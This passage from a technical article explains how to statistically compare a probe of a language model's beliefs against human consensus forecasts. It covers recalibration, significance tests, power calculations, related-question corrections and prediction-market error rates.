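Here logit(q) is ln(q/(1 − q)), and σ converts the result back to a probability. The tester chooses a and b to give the best log score on questions with known outcomes. A value of a between 0 and 1 pulls every output toward 0.5, while b shifts outputs toward "yes" or "no". In the example, a = 0.36 and b = 0 would turn A's 0.98 into 0.80. A negative a would reverse the answers, so the fit also determines which end of the probe's direction means "true".

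Temperature scaling is simpler than Platt scaling because it adjusts only a, but it can't move an output from one side of 0.5 to the other. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), temperature scaling reduced one model's calibration error from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. Isotonic regression is more flexible and can fit any curve that never decreases, but it needs more data. With only about 100 statements per fit, Mishra and colleagues reduced the average error from 0.341 to 0.135 using Platt scaling, but only to 0.234 using isotonic regression. The remaining 0.135 may be mostly noise, since even a perfectly calibrated probe would show an error of roughly 0.1 on a test set of that size.

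Recalibration can remove most of an apparent advantage. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a linear probe had the best Brier score of several confidence measures both before Platt scaling (0.198) and after it (0.184). But the poorly calibrated measures taken from the model's output improved more, and the best of them scored 0.187 after scaling.

The questions used for fitting should be the same kind as those used for the comparison. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that when its probe moved from factual questions to mathematics problems, its ranking carried over but its probability scale did not. The forecasting probe of Sarfati and colleagues had a calibration error of 0.044 on its usual test questions and 0.140 on a set drawn from Al Jazeera's news coverage. Old questions with well-known answers are therefore a poor substitute for recently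 resolved ones. Adjusting the scale without any outcomes is not safe either. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tried a fixed a of √3, on the theory that language models hedge too much, and the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

One curve may not suit every kind of question. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Kevin Murphy, 2026) describes BLF, a forecasting system that uses a hierarchical version of Platt scaling. All questions share a and b, but each source of questions also gets its own offset, and a penalty keeps the offsets small. The offsets help when questions from some sources almost never resolve "yes", because forecasts near zero are right for those sources and a single curve would pull them toward the middle.

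The benefit depended on the forecaster. Kevin Murphy reports results on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √average Brier score), so higher is better. BLF's forecasts were already well calibrated, and neither ordinary nor hierarchical Platt scaling changed its overall result significantly. For a simpler forecaster that started from each source's typical frequency and could not search the web, ordinary Platt scaling lowered the index by 0.1 and the hierarchical version raised it by 2.7.

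For truth candidates, however, offsets can hide the errors the test is meant to detect. If informed people are systematically wrong about one subject, an offset for that subject would partly correct the consensus candidate's mistakes. Recalibrating only on questions where the candidates disagree has the same effect. Suppose B gives each event in a group a probability of 0.95, A gives each 0.60, and 60% of them happen. Recalibrating B on this group alone would change its 0.95 to 0.60 and remove A's advantage. The tester should therefore fit a and b on a broad sample of questions, chosen without regard to whether the candidates disagree, and use offsets only for differences between sources that have nothing to do with human error.

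### The questions that recalibration uses up

By a standard approximation for large samples, each fitted parameter worsens the log score on new questions by an average of 1/(2M) nats, where M is the number of questions used for fitting. Platt scaling has two parameters, so fitting them worsens the score by about 1/M nats per question, or 0.01 nats when M is 100 and 0.0025 when M is 400.

In the bill example, a disagreement of 0.1 carried about 0.037 nats, so 100 or 200 recalibration questions would be enough for candidates that far apart. Forecasts of 0.85 and 0.82 carry only 0.003 nats, about as much as the loss from fitting on 300 questions. But if the candidates are nearly identical and the tester fits both on the same questions, the errors in the two curves will be similar and largely cancel in the difference. It is reasonable to set aside 200 to 400 questions for recalibration, in addition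 to those needed for the comparison.

Leave-one-out fitting avoids setting any questions aside. For each question, the tester fits the recalibration curve on all the others, then applies it to the forecast for that question. Kevin Murphy did this with the 400 questions used to evaluate BLF. The fitting error remains. If several questions depend on the same event, the tester should leave them out together, because otherwise the outcome of one would help recalibrate the forecasts for the rest.

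Recalibration is the best default when the candidates give graded answers and a few hundred suitable questions have resolved. If recalibration makes the two candidates identical, they differed only in scale, and there is no need to choose between them.

### Comparing yes-or-no answers

A tester with few resolved questions can ignore confidence and count how often each candidate is right. In the example, A would win by 80 to 76 without any correction, because its overconfidence doesn't change which side of 0.5 its answers fall on.

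The choice of cutoff still matters. For one of the models Mishra and colleagues tested, the best cutoff ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style of the questions. If a candidate's outputs are shifted toward "yes", a cutoff of 0.5 will turn many correct judgments into wrong answers. This is less of a problem for a contrast-consistent probe, because it averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Swapping the two versions of the question turns an output of 0.7 into 0.3, so 0.5 is the natural cutoff. For other probes, the tester would need some resolved questions to set the cutoff.

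This method also discards most of the evidence when candidates are close. If A and B gave opposite answers to ten of the 100 questions, A's lead of four would mean that A was right on seven of them and B on three. If the two candidates were equally good, A would still lead by at least four 17% of the time. Yes-or-no answers therefore suit candidates that give opposite answers fairly often and whose outputs are nearly all close to 0 or 1, where the degree of confidence means little.

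### Testing whether one candidate adds to the other

A forecast-encompassing test asks whether adding A's forecast to B's improves the prediction of outcomes. With q for A's forecast and q′ for B's, the tester fits

logit(chance of "yes") = β₀ + β_B · logit(q′) + β_A · logit(q)

If β_A is clearly above zero, A contains information that B lacks. If β_B is also close to zero, B adds nothing to A, as we would expect if the model's own belief already took account of everything informed people know. The test needs no separate recalibration, because the fitted coefficients also rescale both candidates' answers.

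Two similar forecasts rise and fall together, so it is hard to tell from the data which one predicts the outcomes. If their logits have correlation r, the variance of each forecast's coefficient is multiplied by roughly 1/(1 − r²), which is about 10 when r is 0.95 and about 50 when r is 0.99.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research, measured how noisy the test is in practice. It fitted the coefficient for AI forecasters over 25 rounds of a forecasting benchmark, using the market price in place of B. It then split the questions randomly in half, ranked the forecasters on each half, and correlated the two rankings. This split-half reliability was 0.22 for the encompassing coefficient and 0.87 for the Brier score, so the coefficient was too noisy to rank individual forecasters.

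Part of the reason may be that these forecasters added so little to the market price that there were few real differences to rank. A test between two particular candidates could do better, but their similarity could also make it worse. In the preprint's experiment on giving models the price, the variance was only 1.3 to 1.6 times what it would have been with unrelated forecasts. Closely matching candidates could raise it by a factor of ten or more.

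The improvement in fit is less sensitive to this overlap than the coefficient is. But even an irrelevant forecast improves the fit to N questions by an average of 1/(2N) nats per question, or 0.005 nats with 100 questions, so the tester has to subtract that amount. After this correction, the improvement is still too unreliable to rank individual forecasters, with a split-half reliability of 0.09. Recalibration can also create a false improvement. When Vaticinus Research recalibrated the market price using a single round of questions, noise in the new price made AI models appear to add 0.05 nats. That is more than the information in the bill example, and it suggests the 1/M approximation can be too optimistic.

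For two nearly identical candidates, a simpler version is more useful. After recalibrating both, the tester finds the mixture that best predicts the outcomes:

q′ + w(q − q′)

The weight w is A's share in a weighted average of the two candidates' answers, so 0 means using B alone and 1 means using A alone. If the tester chooses w to minimize the Brier score, w will be above one half exactly when A has the better Brier score, so checking whether w is above one half gives the same result as comparing the two scores directly. If the candidates' probabilities differ by 0.1 on every question, the standard error of w is at most 0.5 after 100 questions and 0.25 after 400.

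The weight can also show that each candidate has information the other lacks, which the Brier difference does not show. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found this when they mixed a probe's outputs with a model's direct answers, using 500 labeled examples to choose the weight. On science questions, GPT-J answered 84.1% correctly when asked directly, the probe 88.6%, and the mixture 90.5%. The mixture beat the probe in four of six combinations of model and dataset, though some of the gains were small. If two truth candidates gave a result like this, the better one would still be missing something the model represents, and the tester would have reason to look for a third candidate.

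## Calculating how many questions are needed

Once both candidates' answers are on a suitable scale, the number of questions needed depends mostly on how much those answers differ and how sure the tester wants to be. A dozen or so questions can be enough if the candidates disagree sharply on all of them, but it can take more than 10,000 if they almost always agree.

### Yes-or-no answers

Suppose the candidates answer only yes or no. If they are equally accurate, A is as likely as B to be right on each discordant question. The *sign test* checks whether one candidate has been right on too many of these questions for luck to be a good explanation. *McNemar's test* uses the same counts. At the 5% level, the tester will pick a winner between two equally accurate candidates no more than 5% of the time.

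With 20 discordant questions, a candidate needs at least 15 wins. If the candidates are equally good, one of them will reach 15 about 4% of the time. If A is right on 80% of discordant questions, it will reach 15 about 80% of the time, which is the minimum power researchers usually accept.

For larger numbers, an approximation based on the normal distribution works well. If A is right on a share s of the discordant questions, the number of discordant questions that gives 80% power is

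[(0.98 + 0.84·√(s(1 − s))) / (s − 0.5)]²

If only 2% of questions are discordant, it takes about 1,000 questions to find 20 discordant ones. The table gives the totals for other cases. The formula gives 10 for the last row, but exact probabilities give 12, so the table uses 12.

| Share of discordant questions A gets right | Discordant questions | Total if 2% are discordant | Total if 5% are discordant | Total if 10% are discordant |
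|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 194 | 9,700 | 3,880 | 1,940 |
| 70% | 47 | 2,350 | 940 | 470 |
| 80% | 20 | 1,000 | 400 | 200 |
| 90% | 12 | 600 | 240 | 120 |

The tester can count the discordant questions as soon as both candidates have answered. The share of these that A gets right is harder to predict, and a drop from 80% to 60% multiplies the number of questions needed by almost ten.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) simulated McNemar's test for two language models that agree on 90% of items. Only the better model is right on 6% of items and only the other is right on 4%, so the better model is right in 60% of their disagreements. The power was about 25% with 500 items and nearly 80% with 2,000, which fits the 1,940 in the table.

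They add that 500 items would be enough if the models agreed on 97.5% of items and the accuracy gap stayed at 2 percentage points. The models would then disagree on about 12 of the 500 items, and the better model would win 90% of those disagreements, as in the last row of the table. Frequent agreement therefore makes two candidates hard to tell apart only by limiting the accuracy gap, since candidates that differ on 2% of questions can be at most 2 percentage points apart.

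Small comparisons also tend to overestimate the gap when they find a statistically significant one. In Card and colleagues' 500-item example, significant results exaggerated the true gap by a factor of 1.9 on average. Because the number of questions needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, a tester who planned a follow-up from such a result would plan for less than a third of the questions needed.

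### Probabilities

If A gives the true chances, the Brier difference averages δ² per question and has a variance of 4p(1 − p)δ². Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average is δ·√(4p(1 − p)/n). Dividing δ² by this gives the lead A can expect, measured in standard errors, which we can call z. Solving for n gives

n = z² · 4p(1 − p)/δ²

The value of z depends on what the tester wants. The table shows the number of questions needed when the two candidates disagree by 0.1 on events with a true chance near 50%.

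| Goal | z | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| The better candidate is ahead 84% of the time | 1.00 | 100 |
| The better candidate is ahead 95% of the time | 1.645 | 271 |
| The better candidate is ahead 98% of the time | 2.00 | 400 |
| A test at the 5% level has 80% power | 2.80 | 785 |
| A test at the 5% level has 90% power | 3.24 | 1,051 |

The figures of 100 and 400 questions also come from MacKay. A forecaster who is off by 0.1 has a 16% chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400.

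Picking the better candidate takes about a third as many questions as finding a statistically significant difference, because the tester picks whichever candidate has the better score, however small its lead. The expected average Brier difference is +0.01 if A is right and −0.01 if B is right, so the tester picks A when the measured average is above zero. For the tester to pick A 95% of the time when A is right, the expected difference of +0.01 has to be 1.645 standard errors above zero.

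A significance test also allows for the possibility that neither candidate is better. To limit the chance of declaring a winner in that case, the tester moves the dividing line 1.96 standard errors away from zero. For A to cross that line 80% of the time, its average lead has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in total. The number of questions grows with the square of this figure, so the test needs about 2.9 times as many questions, or (2.80/1.645)², as it takes for A to be ahead 95% of the time. With 271 questions, A would be ahead 95% of the time, but its lead would be significant only 38% of the time.

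Picking the candidate that comes out ahead is reasonable if the tester has to use one of the two anyway, because a wrong choice between nearly equal candidates does little harm. But one will always come out ahead, even if both are equally far from the truth, so a claim that the model knows something that informed people don't should rest on a significance test. In a 2010 tournament covering the 64 matches of the football World Cup, MacKay finished first, 0.002 ahead of a colleague who had simply submitted the bookmakers' odds, and concluded that the win was probably luck.

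The next table shows how the number of questions needed changes with the disagreement between the candidates and the true chance. "Test" means 80% power at the 5% level, and "pick" means a 5% chance of choosing the wrong candidate.

| Disagreement δ | Test, chance near 50% | Pick, chance near 50% | Test, chance near 90% | Pick, chance near 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 196 | 68 | 71 | 24 |
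| 0.10 | 785 | 271 | 283 | 97 |
| 0.05 | 3,140 | 1,082 | 1,130 | 390 |
| 0.02 | 19,600 | 6,760 | 7,060 | 2,440 |

Halving the disagreement between the two candidates quadruples the number of questions needed. For the same disagreement, nearly certain events require fewer questions than events with even odds, because their outcomes vary less.

A test needs far fewer questions when the candidates disagree widely. If A gives 0.9, B gives 0.5, and A is right, the formula gives 18 questions for a significance test. The normal approximation is poor with so few questions, and the exact power is 73% rather than 80%. If B is right instead, each event has a 50% chance of happening, so the scores vary more and the formula gives 49. The tester doesn't know which candidate is right, so planning for the larger number is safer.

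Picking between the two candidates is again easier. With 13 questions of this kind, the tester can choose A if at least ten of the events happen and B otherwise. The chance of error is then below 5% whichever candidate is right.

### From correlation to disagreement

Studies often report how strongly two sets of forecasts correlate, rather than how far apart they are. If the two sets have the same average and the same spread (standard deviation), the root mean square disagreement is

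δ = spread × √(2(1 − r))

where r is the correlation.

One example comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that tests how well language models predict real events. For some of its questions, the prompt includes the current forecast from a prediction market or forecasting platform. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, quotes the benchmark's team as saying that several models copy this forecast. Forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts it had seen and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

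Suppose two truth candidates this similar each had an average forecast of 0.5 and a spread of 0.35. Their disagreement would be 0.35 × √0.012, or about 0.04. If one of them gives the true chances, 4p(1 − p) averages 0.51. If the size of the disagreement is also unrelated to how uncertain the question is, a significance test would need about 2,700 questions, and picking the better candidate would need about 940. With 122 questions, the better candidate would have the worse score about 28% of the time.

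| Correlation | Disagreement δ | Test | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.11 | 327 | 113 |
| 0.98 | 0.07 | 817 | 282 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 1,634 | 563 |
| 0.994 | 0.04 | 2,723 | 939 |
| 0.999 | 0.016 | 16,300 | 5,630 |

These numbers are sensitive to the assumptions. At a correlation of 0.994, a spread of 0.25 would raise the number of questions needed for a significance test to about 7,850, while a spread of 0.42 would lower it to about 1,090. If the candidates disagreed only on questions with a true chance near 50%, the test would need about 5,340 questions at a spread of 0.35.

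Correlation also ignores differences in scale and in average. One candidate could always say 0.98 or 0.02 where the other says 0.80 or 0.20, and their correlation would be 1. If one candidate's forecasts were 0.05 higher on average, that would add 0.0025 to δ², more than the 0.0015 that comes from a correlation of 0.994. The tester should therefore recalibrate both candidates, then calculate δ directly from their answers. The correlation is useful mainly when nothing else is available.

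Correlations this high are not rare among forecasters who have seen the market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analyzed 531 sets of ForecastBench forecasts that each covered at least 50 resolved market questions. The correlation with the market price was above 0.95 in 77 of them, and above 0.99 in nine of those. Dominus points out that a high correlation does not prove copying. Whatever its cause, though, it means that many resolved questions are needed to tell the forecaster apart from the market.

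### When the better candidate is also partly wrong

So far, we have assumed that one candidate gives the true chances. A feature inside a model will usually have errors, which reduce its *edge* (its true average Brier difference) without reducing the disagreement between the candidates.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate how many questions it takes to show that an AI agent has an edge over the market. They assume that the agent and the market always differ by 0.15, that the true chances are near 50%, and that the test looks only for an advantage on the agent's side. For 80% power at the 5% level, this gives

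n = 0.139 / edge²

An edge of 0.02 takes about 350 questions, and an edge of 0.01 takes about 1,390, or four times as many. These figures assume a one-sided test. If the market could also turn out to be the better forecaster, a two-sided test would be more appropriate, and an edge of 0.02 would take about 440 questions.

The fourfold increase comes from holding the disagreement at 0.15 while the edge shrinks. For an agent that gives the true chances, the edge is the square of the disagreement, δ², so a smaller edge means a smaller disagreement and less noise, and halving the edge only doubles the number of questions. At an edge of 0.02, the disagreement is 0.14, and the one-sided test takes about 310 questions and the two-sided test about 390. At an edge of 0.01, the disagreement is 0.10, and the tests take about 620 and 785.

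Both calculations are correct, but they describe different agents. An agent that differs from the market by 0.15 and has an edge of only 0.01 makes sizable errors of its own. For example, if the market's probability is 0.39 and the true probability is 0.50, the agent's estimate might be 0.54.

The mixture weight w, A's share in the average of the two candidates that best predicts the outcomes, gives a simple way to allow for such errors. A's edge is (2w − 1)δ², so the formula becomes

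n = z² · 4p(1 − p) / ((2w − 1)²δ²)

If A gives the true chances, w is 1, and telling the candidates apart takes 785 questions, as before, when they disagree by 0.1 near even odds. The number rises to about 1,230 when w is 0.9, about 3,140 when w is 0.75, and about 19,600 when w is 0.6. When w is 0.5, the candidates are equally good, so no number of questions will show that one is better.

The earlier tables therefore give minimums. A sensible plan would assume a w of perhaps 0.75, which multiplies every figure by four. In a simulation by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, three agents based their forecasts on the true chances plus some noise. After about 350 questions, they led the market by 0.003 to 0.005, but none of these leads was significant.

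Results from an earlier comparison can replace some of the assumptions. On 57 resolved ForecastBench questions, a panel of superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) had an average Brier score of 0.0830 against the market's 0.1003. Dominus gives a 95% interval of 0.0016 to 0.0354 for the superforecasters' advantage of 0.0173, which implies that the difference in Brier scores had a standard deviation of about 0.065 per question. A new test would need about 110 questions to have 80% power to detect an advantage of 0.0173. But an interval that barely excludes zero may overstate the advantage. If the true advantage were half as large and the standard deviation the same, the test would need about 440 questions.

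### Planning with the candidates' actual answers

The tables assume that every question has the same disagreement and the same true chance. Real questions vary, but the tester doesn't need to average them by guesswork, because both candidates' answers are available before any question resolves. If A gives the true chances, its expected lead in standard errors is

z = Σδ² / √(Σ 4q(1 − q)δ²)

where each sum covers all the questions and q is A's probability. To find the expected lead if B is right, the tester replaces q with B's probability, q′. Both leads should be at least 1.645 for picking, or 2.80 for a significance test.

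Suppose there are 1,000 questions. On 980 of them, A gives a probability of 0.85 and B gives 0.82. On the other 20, A gives 0.9 and B gives 0.5. If A is right, its expected lead is 3.2 standard errors, so a significance test has about 90% power. If B is right, its expected lead is 2.1 standard errors and the power is about 56%. So 1,000 questions are enough to pick a candidate, but not enough to be confident of a significant result whichever candidate is right.

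If A is right, the 20 questions with large disagreements would give an expected lead of 3.0 on their own, compared with 1.3 for the other 980. The total number of questions is therefore a poor measure of a comparison's strength. When candidates mostly agree, the tester should count the large disagreements.

Simulation is more reliable than the formula when there are few questions or when the scores include occasional extreme values. The tester can adapt the general method of Card and colleagues as follows.

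1. Assume that A's probabilities are the true chances, and draw a random outcome for each question.
2. Score both candidates on these outcomes and apply the test.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The share of runs in which the test favors A is the power.
4. Do the same with B's probabilities as the true chances.

A simulation in the Metaculus Journal, published by a forecasting platform, compared a perfect forecaster with forecasters whose log odds contained random noise. It drew true chances evenly between 0 and 1, and the perfect forecaster stated them exactly. In the 50-question tournament mentioned earlier, a noisy forecaster won 24% of the time, and one with twice as much noise won 8% of the time. Even with 100 questions and what the journal calls a fairly large difference in performance, the result was statistically significant less than half the time.

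We can check these results using the weight of evidence. When disagreements are small, its variance is about twice its mean, so after n questions with an average weight of K nats, the better forecaster's expected lead is √(nK/2) standard errors. The log scores of the perfect forecaster and the noisiest one were 0.501 and 0.581, so K is 0.08. After 50 questions, the expected lead is 1.4 standard errors, so the noisiest forecaster should win about 8% of the time, as it did. A significance test with 80% power would need about 200 questions for the noisiest forecaster and more than 700 for the one with half as much noise.

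This step is still necessary with a proper scoring rule. Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, point out that a proper rule favors the true probabilities only on average, over infinitely many outcomes. They tested five common rules on 19 kinds of error in forecasts of several quantities at once, and found that the rules often failed to detect basic errors in samples of realistic size. Yes-or-no questions are simpler, but the warning still applies, and the tester can measure a rule's power on the actual questions before relying on it.

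### Measuring the uncertainty of the result

Both candidates should answer the same questions, and the tester should analyze the difference in their scores on each question rather than compare two averages. Suppose the true chance is 0.8, A gives 0.8 and B gives 0.7. Most of the variation in each candidate's score comes from whether the event happens. This moves both scores in the same direction, so it largely cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A paired significance test takes about 500 questions, compared with about 6,500 per candidate if each answered its own set.

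Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for paired comparisons of language models:

n = 7.85 × (variance of the score difference) / (average score difference)²

Here 7.85 is 2.80 squared. Miller calculates how many questions it takes to detect an average difference of 0.03 between two models whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Miller uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference between the two scores and gets 969 questions. But under the stated assumptions, each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and their covariance is 1/24, so the variance of the difference is 1/12 and the correct number is about 727.

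Miller's formula also includes the randomness in a model's answers, which the tester can reduce by asking each question several times and averaging the scores. A probe gives the same output whenever it reads the same activations, so this randomness only matters if the tester gets a candidate's answers by sampling text from the model.

After the questions resolve, the tester can estimate the variance from the observed differences. Lai and colleagues offer a more cautious method, which replaces the unknown p(1 − p) with its largest possible value, 1/4. A 95% interval for the edge is then the average Brier difference plus or minus 1.96δ/√n, where δ is the root mean square disagreement. This interval is valid even if the forecasts depend on earlier outcomes, but it is too wide when many events are nearly certain. In the 0.994 example, using it would roughly double the number of questions needed,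 from 2,700 to 5,300.

Lai and colleagues applied the method to almost 22 months of rain forecasts for Queens, New York. Forecasts made one day ahead had a better Brier score than those made two days ahead, by 0.021 ± 0.010. Forecasts made four days ahead scored better than those made five days ahead by 0.010 ± 0.011. This interval includes zero, so it doesn't confirm a real difference, even with more than 600 days of forecasts.

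The *Diebold–Mariano test*, which economists developed to compare forecasts, divides the average score difference by its standard error and checks whether the result is too far from zero for chance to explain. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, emphasizes that the test needs no information about how the forecasts were made, so it works for surveys, markets and expert judgment. By the same reasoning, it works for probes. The test assumes that the score difference has a stable average and variance over time, and that the correlation between the differences on two questions depends only on how far apart in time the questions are. If A's advantage came from knowledge that goes out of date, the average difference would drift, and a single figure for the whole period would be misleading. Diebold recommends plotting the differences over time to check for this.

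### Related questions

All the numbers so far assume independent questions. Ten questions about the same election can have closely linked outcomes, and counting them as ten separate pieces of evidence would make the result look more certain than it is. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent questions that would carry as much information. For n questions in groups of m, it is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

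where ρ is the correlation between the Brier differences of two questions in the same group. For 500 questions in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3, this gives 500/3.7, or about 135. To match 785 independent questions, the tester would need about 2,900.

Adding questions to a group soon stops helping. With a correlation of 0.3, a group of ten gives as much information as 2.7 independent questions, and a group of 100 gives as much as 3.3, which is the limit for a group of any size. Twenty questions on twenty new events would therefore add far more than twenty more on the same election.

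Miller found that the effect can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error of a model's score was three times as large after accounting for the shared passages, so the questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. MGSM has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, and accounting for this grouping made the standard error 1.9 times as large, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. These figures are for single models' scores, and the correlation between score differences could be higher or lower.

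For truth candidates, the effect of related questions depends on the direction of the disagreements. The random part of the Brier difference is −2X(q′ − q), so two related questions reinforce each other if A is above B on both, and offset each other if A is above B on one and below it on the other. For example, if ten questions ask whether ten members of a party will win their seats, and A gives each member a higher chance than B does, a good night for the party would favor A on all ten questions and a bad night would favor B. If A were higher on five and lower on five, much of this effect would cancel. A consensus candidate that is wrong about a whole subject will tend to differ from A in the same direction throughout, so the questions most likely to expose the error are also the most likely to provide overlapping evidence.

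The tester can account for this without estimating ρ by using a *clustered standard error*. To calculate it, the tester subtracts the overall average from each Brier difference, adds up the results within each group, squares each group total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. Results with the same sign add up to large group totals, which increase the standard error, while results with opposite signs cancel and reduce it. The method needs a few dozen groups to be reliable, because with five or six the estimate is mostly noise. The tester also has to put related questions in the same group. Two questions about different countries may both depend on the price of oil, and if they are in separate groups, the calculation will treat them as independent.

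## How often human consensus is wrong enough to help

If A gives the true chances and B matches the human consensus forecast, the difference between them on each question equals the consensus's error. The number of informative questions therefore depends on how wrong the consensus is and whether the model is more accurate on the same questions, both of which vary a lot by subject.

### Most market questions are nearly settled

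ForecastBench takes its market questions from the platforms INFER, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket. In August 2026, Dominus found that half of these questions had a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1. The market price had an average Brier score of about 0.077, compared with 0.25 for always answering 0.5.

That score limits how often the market can favor the wrong answer. Suppose the prices are calibrated, and let m be the probability the market gives to the less likely answer. The market then favors the wrong answer with probability m, and its expected Brier score is m(1 − m). Since m is at most one half, m lies between one and two times this expected score. An average score of 0.077 therefore means the market favors the wrong answer on 77 to 154 questions in 1,000.

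Accounting for the nearly settled half narrows this estimate to roughly 90 to 130. If prices in that half are spread evenly, the less likely answer has a probability of 2.5% on average, so it turns out to be right on only 12 or 13 of 500 such questions. Nearly all the other surprises come from the half where prices were less extreme.

### The consensus's Brier score is a ceiling

The market's average Brier score is 0.077. The lowest possible score is zero, which requires assigning 100% probability to every correct outcome, so no candidate can beat the market by more than 0.077 on average.

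Real forecasters fall far short of this ceiling. On 57 ForecastBench questions, the superforecasters beat the market by about 17% of the market's score. Fresh news also removes some of the market's error. Dominus compared two prices for each of 3,175 questions, taken ten days apart. The earlier prices scored 0.0843 and the later ones 0.0767, a reduction of 9%.

Expressing A's advantage as a share of the ceiling simplifies the calculation of how many questions are needed. Let C be the consensus's average Brier score and f the share of it that A removes. If A gives the true chances, δ² averages fC and p(1 − p) averages (1 − f)C. Putting these into the earlier formula gives

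n = z² · 4(1 − f)/f

Because C cancels, the number of questions needed depends on what fraction of people's error better knowledge could remove, so a subject where people do badly is not automatically a better place to look. For a significance test with 80% power, A needs about 150 questions if it removes 17% of the consensus's score, 280 if it removes 10%, 600 if it removes 5%, and 3,100 if it removes 1%.

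These figures assume that the size of the disagreement is unrelated to how uncertain the question is. If A disagreed with the market only on questions near even odds, removing 10% of a score of 0.077 would take about 1,020 questions instead of 280.

A can't reach the part of the ceiling that is due to chance. Suppose a model has learned more chemistry than any person, and the tester asks it about 1,000 football matches. If nothing it has learned improves on the betting odds, its best forecast for each match is the odds. Its belief and the consensus candidate then give the same probabilities, so f is zero. A tie on market questions is therefore weak evidence that the model has no more knowledge than people do, since its extra knowledge may concern things nobody bets on.

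### Where forecasters gain on markets

Forecasters do best relative to the market when the market price is near 0.5. Dominus sorted 423,396 forecasts by how far the price was from 0.5. Compared with the market, the average forecaster did 0.035 better on the least certain questions than on the nearly settled ones. Most of these forecasters did worse than the market overall, so much of that difference comes from smaller losses rather than gains. Among the 90 entries that beat the market or were statistically indistinguishable from it, the difference was 0.013.

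Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, found a similar pattern on Kalshi, a US prediction market. They asked ten language models about 150 markets at five points between each market's opening and its close, without showing them the price. With web search, seven of the ten models had a better (lower) Brier score than the market when the price was between 40 and 60 cents, and none did when it was below 10 or above 90 cents. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a Brier score 30% lower than the market's on the near-even questions and 69% higher on the near-certain ones.

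Claude differed from the market price by more than 0.2 in 303 of its 750 forecasts, or about 400 per 1,000. It won 81% of these disagreements when the market was near even, but only 20% when the market was near certain, so a large disagreement with a near-certain market was usually Claude's mistake.

The near-even result is less reliable than it looks. It rests on 68 forecasts, some of which concern the same market at different times, and Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Also, 73% of the markets resolved "no". If the near-even markets resolved "no" about as often, a forecaster who habitually leaned toward "no" would have beaten a price of 50 cents without knowing anything about the events.

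Timing also made a large difference. Four models did better than the market just after it opened, but none did just before it closed. Lee and colleagues suggest that early prices reflect few traders, so a model can add more public information. New markets may therefore provide more informative questions, but these take longer to resolve.

A truth candidate would often have less information than these models, because a probe reads only what the model has learned and what is in the prompt. In *TimeSeek*, web search improved every model's overall result, but even with it no model beat the market overall. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* gave models only the question. On Polymarket questions that resolved from mid-2025 onward, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" scored about 0.216. Newer models will do better, but where a model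 still has less information than the market, outcomes will favor the consensus candidate.

### Market errors by subject

A market's error may come from chance, missing information or poor calibration, which is the easiest of the three to measure. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analyzed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. The Kalshi results, shown in the table, are higher than the ForecastBench figure partly because Le left out trades priced below 5 cents or above 95 cents.

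| Subject | Brier score | Part due to poor calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.119 | 0.024 |
| Finance | 0.156 | 0.000 |
| Entertainment | 0.160 | 0.001 |
| Weather | 0.172 | 0.000 |
| Crypto | 0.174 | 0.000 |
| Sports | 0.185 | 0.000 |

Sports has the highest ceiling, but a candidate could gain there only by knowing more about the matches. Politics has the lowest ceiling, but its prices were too close to 50%, and correcting their scale would remove a fifth of the score. Political contracts priced at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time, a consensus error of 0.14. Le found the same tendency in politics on Polymarket.

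The 353 million trades are weaker evidence for this than the same number of independent trades would be, because many of them concern the same event. The political trades on Kalshi came from 850 groups of related contracts. Across all subjects, the standard errors were around 50 times as large after accounting for this grouping.

Prices also tended to be too close to 50% long before a market closed. In the last hour before closing, they needed almost no correction on average. More than a month before closing, correcting them meant multiplying the log odds by about 1.3, which turns a price of 70 cents into a probability of 75%. The consensus may therefore contain more error on questions that take longer to resolve.

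Extreme market prices are accurate on average. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) studied 588 million Polymarket trades. Weighting each market equally, they found that purchases below 10 cents and purchases at 90 cents or more were both mispriced by only about a quarter of a percentage point on average. Larger errors in opposite directions can cancel out in these averages, but a candidate could not gain much by moving all extreme prices the same way.

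Even the direction of the error depended on how the questions were grouped. Buyers of unlikely outcomes lost 6.3% of their money when each market had equal weight, but gained 4.1% when each event had equal weight. The 614,883 markets that traded belonged to 255,427 events, so there were far fewer separate tests than markets.

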